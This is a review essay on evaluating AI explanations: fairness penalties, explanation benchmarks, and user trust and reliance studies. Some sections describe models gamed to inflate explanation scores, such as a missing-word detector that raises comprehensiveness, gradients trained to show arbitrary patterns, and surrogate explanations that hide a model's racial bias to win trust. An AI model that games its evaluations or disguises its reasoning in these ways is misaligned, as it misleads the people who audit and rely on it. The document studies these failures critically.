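Most of the reduction in the gap came from the adversary, and most of the improvement in plausibility came from the highlighted words. Under Integrated Gradients, the reductions in the gap from using each alone (0.006 and 0.022) add up to the reduction from using both.

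The SHAP gaps are too small to interpret. They come from 1,400 scored rows divided among eight groups. Given the spread of scores implied by the paper's effect sizes, chance alone would put about 0.05 between the best and worst groups even if all eight were equal. The Integrated Gradients gaps use 26,721 rows, so sampling error is a smaller concern, but most of those rows must come from posts in the training set, because the test set has only 1,924 posts. The researchers also used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much the gap would vary between training runs.

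The paper's figures also conflict. RoBERTa's accuracy is 0.692 in one table and 0.748 in another. The reported gap for BERT, an older model, is 0.08, but its best and worst groups score 0.58 and 0.47, a gap of 0.11. It is also unclear whether improving fairness lowers accuracy. Adding the adversary to training with highlighted words raises accuracy from 0.756 to 0.763 in the ablation, but lowers it from 0.784 to 0.768 in an appendix. The adversary plausibly narrows the gap, but the experiment needs repeating with several seeds and unseen posts to establish by how much.

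### The same reasons for every group

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, propose a penalty called GCIG, for group counterfactual Integrated Gradients. It compares two explanations of the same person. For a woman who repaid her loan, one explanation takes the average woman who repaid as its baseline, and the other takes the average man who repaid. The penalty is the distance between the two attributions after rescaling each to the same length:

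$$V(x;y)=\bigl\|\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}(x;b_{y,0})-\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}(x;b_{y,1})\bigr\|_2$$

Here b is the average person with outcome y in group 0 or group 1. The training method, FairX, adds two penalties to the task loss, this one and another for unequal error rates.

In a linear model, each feature's attribution is its weight times the distance from the baseline. The applicant's own data therefore cancel out when the two attributions are compared, and before rescaling they differ by the weight times the difference between the group averages. The penalty thus discourages the model from using features whose averages differ between groups. Such features can still be legitimate predictors, so the penalty is broader than Popoola and Sheppard suggest in their survey, where they interpret it as a penalty on group-dependent reasoning that has no legitimate predictive justification. Suppose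 men who repay have average debts of 12,000 and women who repay have 9,000, while higher debt predicts default equally well for both. The penalty would discourage the model from using debt, just as it would discourage it from using postcode.

On four datasets, FairX reduced the average GCIG disparity by 65 to 82 per cent compared with ordinary training, while F1, a measure of predictive performance, changed by less than 0.01. Training took roughly 8 to 16 times as long. FairX had the lowest disparity on every dataset, but it was the only method compared that was trained to reduce it, and Popoola and Sheppard did not test whether its explanations were better on any other measure. The COMPAS results also conflict. Ordinary training has a disparity of 0.193 in the main results but 0.030 in the ablation, which is lower than FairX's main result of 0.034. In the ablation, adding the GCIG penalty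 alone reduced the disparity only to 0.028.

Making a model's decisions fairer does not reliably make its explanations fairer. Across 140 trained models, Popoola and Sheppard found that differences in the error-rate gap explained only 6 per cent of the variation in GCIG disparity. Balagopalan and colleagues retrained a neural network on the law-school data to give more equal pass rates. The accuracy gap of its decision-tree surrogate fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but the AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0. When they reduced the difference in pass rates to close to 1 point, the model predicted that over 99 per cent of students would pass, and a surrogate can imitate such a model almost perfectly by always predicting "pass".

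### Choosing among finished models

Developers can also train several models and compare them. Ross and colleagues do this when no expert has marked the irrelevant features. They train one model, mark the features with the steepest slopes, train a second model that must avoid those features, and repeat. An expert then inspects the models and chooses the one with the best reasons. On the digits with gray squares, the second model matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares, but by the last round some models were using the squares again.

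FEU, described in the survey by Popoola and Sheppard, automates this choice by searching over model settings and decision thresholds. It compares models on three measures: predictive performance, equal rates of positive decisions between groups, and equal stability of explanations between groups. It looks for models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on another. The search doesn't need gradients, so it could directly use a ranking-based gap like Fair-REF's.

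However, choosing the best of many scores also selects for luck. Suppose 50 models all have a true explanation gap of 0.10, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest measured gap will be about 0.055, although the model with that gap is no better than the rest. The developer should measure the chosen model again on new cases before reporting its score.

### Better scores without better explanations

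Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far a score can rise while the explanations stay the same. One such score is comprehensiveness, which measures how much the probability of the model's original answer drops when an evaluator removes the highlighted words. To raise this score on film reviews, they added a detector that recognizes texts with words missing. If the text is complete, the system gives the original model's output. If the highlighted words are missing, it sets the probability of the original answer to zero.

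| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random highlighting | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Random highlighting with the detector scored higher than LIME without it. Hsia and colleagues built the detector deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce one. But training a model to maximize comprehensiveness would reward it for using such a detector, and a large language model could easily learn to recognize texts with missing words.

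Training can also produce a chosen explanation directly. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a test in which an added training term made a network's gradients match an arbitrary patch in the corner of every image. Accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. The term is mathematically similar to the penalty of Ross and colleagues, since both depend on the gradient. The difference appears only in the networks' behavior, since the one Ross and colleagues trained stopped making mistakes when the gray squares changed.

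Ross and colleagues say their method assumes that constraining a model's explanations should constrain its behavior if the explanations describe that behavior faithfully. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gives a reason to doubt this assumption. As networks came to rely more on features that researchers had planted in the images, most heat maps gave those features hardly any more weight, although SHAP did register a watermark. A penalty based on a heat map that does not respond to such reliance would do little to change it.

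Rewarding agreement with people carries a different risk, because it makes explanations more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. In Fair-REF, one output learns to predict highlighted words and a separate one classifies the post, so the model can learn which words people would highlight without using them to classify. Talukdar and colleagues themselves caution against treating plausibility as faithfulness.

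The best reply to these objections is to keep some explanation methods and measures, quite different from the ones used in training, for the final test only. In the experiment with the corner patch, the added term targeted only plain gradients, but it also ruined the maps of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, which depend on gradients too. A training method that made gradients look better would probably make those maps look better as well, so their agreement would add little evidence. The held-out test also loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes.

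A test of behavior is harder to pass by accident. Suppose the bank penalizes reliance on postcode during training, and the attribution for postcode falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The bank could then run the paired-application test suggested earlier for auditors, using 100 pairs that differ only in postcode. If the decisions differed within 12 pairs before training and 11 afterwards, the training has changed the explanation but barely changed the model's reliance on postcode. If the number falls to zero, the bank should still compare approval rates between groups, in case the model now relies on another proxy for race.

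## Explanation quality and user trust

Trust is an attitude in which a person believes a system will do what they expect and accepts the risk that it won't. Reliance is behavior, such as following the system's advice. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do what people expect of it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2020) adds that trust always concerns a particular expectation, which it calls a contract. A loan officer may trust the bank's model to predict defaults accurately but not to treat racial groups equally, and may be right about one and wrong about the other.

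Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose loan officers trust the model because its screen looks professional. Their trust is unwarranted even if the model is accurate, because they would still trust the model if it got worse. The researchers therefore propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If officers rate their trust at 4.2 out of 5 when the model is right 90 per cent of the time and at 4.1 when it is right 60 per cent of the time, very little of that trust is warranted. An evaluator could run the test with and without explanations to see whether explanations make trust more sensitive to the model's real quality.

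A good explanation should lower trust in a model that is wrong, even though researchers often give higher trust as a reason for explaining models. An explanation can also help without changing trust overall. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that does no better than chance on average, but whose explanations let users see which kinds of case it handles more reliably, so they know when to believe it.

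### Following right and wrong advice

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a user follows, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. If a system gives a user 100 pieces of advice on yes-or-no decisions and 80 are right, over-reliance is measured on the 20 wrong pieces and under-reliance on the 80 right ones.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| User follows | 76 | 15 |
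| User rejects | 4 | 5 |

Under-reliance is 4 ÷ 80, or 5 per cent, and over-reliance is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent. The user makes 81 correct decisions, only one more than if they had followed all of the AI's advice.

A second user also follows 91 pieces of advice, including all 80 right ones and 11 wrong ones. This user's over-reliance is 55 per cent, and 89 decisions are correct. Only comparing the two users' decisions with the right answers can distinguish them. Both follow the system equally often and may feel equally confident in it, so a trust questionnaire could easily give them the same score.

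Some researchers combine the two rates into appropriate reliance, the share of all advice that people handle correctly (81 and 89 per cent here). This measure can rise without any improvement in judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that combined several kinds of input, the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Appropriate reliance was 61.8 per cent when participants saw only the overall advice, and 66.9 per cent when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of input. With the extra information, participants were more willing to follow advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across the experiment, about two thirds of the advice they rejected was right, so following more of it at random would also have raised the score. Following all the advice would have scored 75 per cent, higher than participants scored with any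 version of the interface.

### Trust questionnaires

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends two questionnaires, each with eight statements that users rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The satisfaction scale covers users' views of the explanation, including whether it is complete, detailed enough and useful for their goals. The trust scale covers their views of the system, including whether it is predictable, whether they are wary of it, and whether it performs better than a novice.

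One statement on the trust scale is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." If a system is right 80 per cent of the time, a well-informed user should disagree. Explanations that help users notice the system's errors might therefore lower the trust score.

There is little evidence that the satisfaction and trust scales are valid. In a test of the satisfaction scale, eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 and deliberately bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level. The published scale has eight statements rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version. For the trust scale, Hoffman and colleagues infer reliability from its overlap with older questionnaires.

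They also advise measuring trust repeatedly, because it changes with experience, and looking for justified mistrust as well as justified trust. If users rated their trust after each piece of advice, an evaluator could check whether the ratings were higher when the advice was right.

Questionnaire scores are only a rough guide to behavior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores and how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. People who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. A developer who optimized the questionnaire score might therefore discourage people from checking the evidence.

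*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a weak correlation between explainability and trust, about 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so the result concerns how much people trusted the systems, not whether they should have. The review's methods are also unclear, since it excluded qualitative studies but counts 30 that used methods such as interviews and observation.

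### Winning trust for a biased model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation can win trust. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether that person would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

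Forty-one of these students each saw either the model's real rules or one of three surrogates, along with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | 98.9% | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Surrogate 2 | 97.3% | Absent | Absent | 70% |
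| Surrogate 3 | 98.2% | Absent | Shown | 88% |

The three surrogates had almost the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot explain why trust ranged from 10 to 88 per cent. The students' written reasons confirm that they mainly looked for race and gender. Each group had only about ten students, but that range is far too large to be due to chance. The study is weaker evidence about what people would do in practice, because the students answered a hypothetical question and risked nothing. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user faces a risk.

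The students reacted sensibly to what they saw, but two of the surrogates hid what mattered to them. In a follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the same model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result suggests that users are harder to mislead when they choose the questions, provided the software answers accurately.

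### Showing people the whole model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of unfaithful explanations by showing people the model itself. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model with either two or eight features. Some of them saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. For 11 of the 12 test apartments, all versions of the model made the same prediction, so only the presentation differed.

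People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed that model. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than its users.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this error less than people who could not, even though their screens showed the $350,000 figure. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

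The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's errors better than people in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, some people also saw a note that the apartment was unusual. For them, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

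Stated confidence again did not reliably predict behavior. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in the model's predictions (0.25 points on a five-point scale) than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

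### Explanations and accuracy

A developer could also give users a confidence figure, which takes less work to produce than an explanation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) compared the two on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions, making it about as accurate as people working alone. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

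People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people alone. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, accuracy was 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

This average combines two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the test questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Explanations by a human expert, intended as an upper limit on quality, did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews. The expert wrote arguments for an answer, not descriptions of what the model had used, so this result concerns plausibility and does not show whether more faithful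 explanations would help.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with the advice alone by only 0.09. This means a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform someone with advice alone about 52.5 per cent of the time. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

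Results still differ between individual studies. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a diabetes management experiment with 108 people, text explanations were among the features that improved decision accuracy. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that explanations based on features, examples or both improved any form of reliance.

People working with AI often make worse decisions than the better of the two would make alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found an average shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations across more than 100 experiments, though combinations brought gains when people alone were more accurate than the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents update as new studies appear, puts the shortfall at 0.35. These figures cover AI assistance in general and do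 not show how much explanations contributed, but they do mean that evaluators should compare people using explanations with the AI alone, as well as with unaided people.

### From a better score to a better decision

Developers who try to improve users' decisions by improving an explanation score assume that a better score brings better understanding, that better understanding makes users' trust track the system's reliability, and that this leads to better decisions. The table gives the most direct evidence for each assumption from the experiments described so far.

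| Assumption | Inclusiveness | Safety | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score improves understanding | Only a simulation of unequal fidelity | None | Smoothed gradients helped people no more than plain ones |
| Understanding makes trust follow reliability | None | People who saw the weights corrected a large error less | Students rejected a biased model when they could see its bias |
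| Trust that follows reliability improves decisions | None | Less agreement with uncertain advice, but no significant gain in accuracy | None |

The first assumption is the least studied. Haag could not analyse whether more valid explanations helped people more, because too few of the experiments reported validity. The best direct evidence is a small study by Yeh and colleagues, in which 16 people distinguished two classifiers much better with explanations designed for low infidelity. But faithfulness is not enough. In the apartment experiments, explanations showing eight weights were as faithful as those showing two, yet people who saw all eight were the worst at predicting the model's output.

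The second assumption seems to hold when an explanation reveals something the reader already knows to be wrong. The law students, for example, had firm views about race and gender. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, the only group that clearly rejected the flawed classifier knew which spurious features to look for. Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation creates warranted trust only if the reader understands the model's real reasoning and can compare it with an idea of good reasoning. A refused applicant who knows nothing about lending may understand every word of an explanation and still be unable to judge it. Understanding can also be uneven. In the board-game study, people described the agent better but may have predicted it worse.

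Another part of *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* provides the safety entry for the third assumption. Whenever the AI was unsure, the researchers showed people the argument for its second choice. People then agreed less with the uncertain advice, as they should, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. One reason is that rejecting wrong advice reveals the right answer in a yes-or-no decision, but not when there are more options. A person who rejects 20 wrong answers to four-option questions still has three options left for each question, and would get only about seven right by guessing.

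One experiment could test all three assumptions. It would randomly assign participants explanations with high or low scores, measure how well the participants predict the model's outputs, and record whether they follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. To test robustness, some explanations should be produced by an attack. The bail study is close to this design, but its participants judged whether to deploy the model and did not decide individual defendants' cases.

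### Telling readers about weaknesses

Warning people about the limits of explanations was not enough to stop them from being misled in one study. Lakkaraju and Bastani told every student that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes, but 88 per cent of those who saw the most misleading explanation still trusted the model. Because every student received the warning, it is impossible to tell from the study whether it had any effect.

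*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes another experiment, in which 400 people used AI advice to answer reasoning questions and estimate quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, and some got advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the AI.

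A general warning can have this result because it makes people more cautious about correct advice too. Suppose the first user in the earlier example reads a disclaimer and then follows 66 of the 80 correct pieces of advice and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 75 to 60 per cent, but correct decisions also fall, from 81 to 74.

Warnings tied to a particular case, such as the note about the unusual apartment, look more promising. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also describes an experiment in which explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when sources were provided or when an explanation was visibly inconsistent, which gives the reader a reason to doubt that particular answer.

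None of these experiments tested whether it helps to tell people how faithful or stable an explanation is. The law students saw a fidelity figure, but the study had no comparison group without one. Showing a high fidelity figure could even be harmful. Cau (2025) cites six studies suggesting that people agree with an AI more when they read that it is highly accurate, and a high fidelity figure might have the same effect. The surrogate that convinced 88 per cent of the law students who saw it was presented with a fidelity of 98.2 per cent. A bank that publishes such a figure should therefore also explain its limits, for example that a surrogate can match the model's decisions without using the same features. Researchers should also test whether applicants understand that explanation.

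### Differences between groups of users

Trust should follow a model's reliability equally closely for every group of users. If a diagnostic model is right for 90 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, women have good reason to trust it less, so equal trust across groups is not the right goal. An evaluator therefore needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately for each group.

Few studies provide these rates, and the clearest comparison concerns expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When both groups saw only an incorrect AI label, the tutors were wrong 66.0 per cent of the time and the online workers 75.5 per cent (p = .034). The online workers also did worse when the AI highlighted parts of the text, but the groups did not differ significantly when it gave only its reasoning. The study counts every wrong answer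 as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong, including mistakes people would have made anyway. People without AI suggestions had a lower error rate, so the AI did cause some of the errors. Without suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly.

There is much less evidence about protected attributes. The 47 law students included 27 men and 20 women, and five were African American, but each condition had about ten students, too few to compare reliably by gender or race. Haag could not even analyse AI literacy, because too few studies had measured it.

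Measuring over-reliance by group takes a lot of data because only responses to wrong advice count. An evaluator needs about 325 independent responses to wrong advice from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 65 and 75 per cent. If the advice is right 80 per cent of the time, that means about 1,600 responses per group, and more if each person gives several. Including more wrong advice would reduce this number, but participants who see a system fail more often than it does in practice will probably trust it less than real users would.
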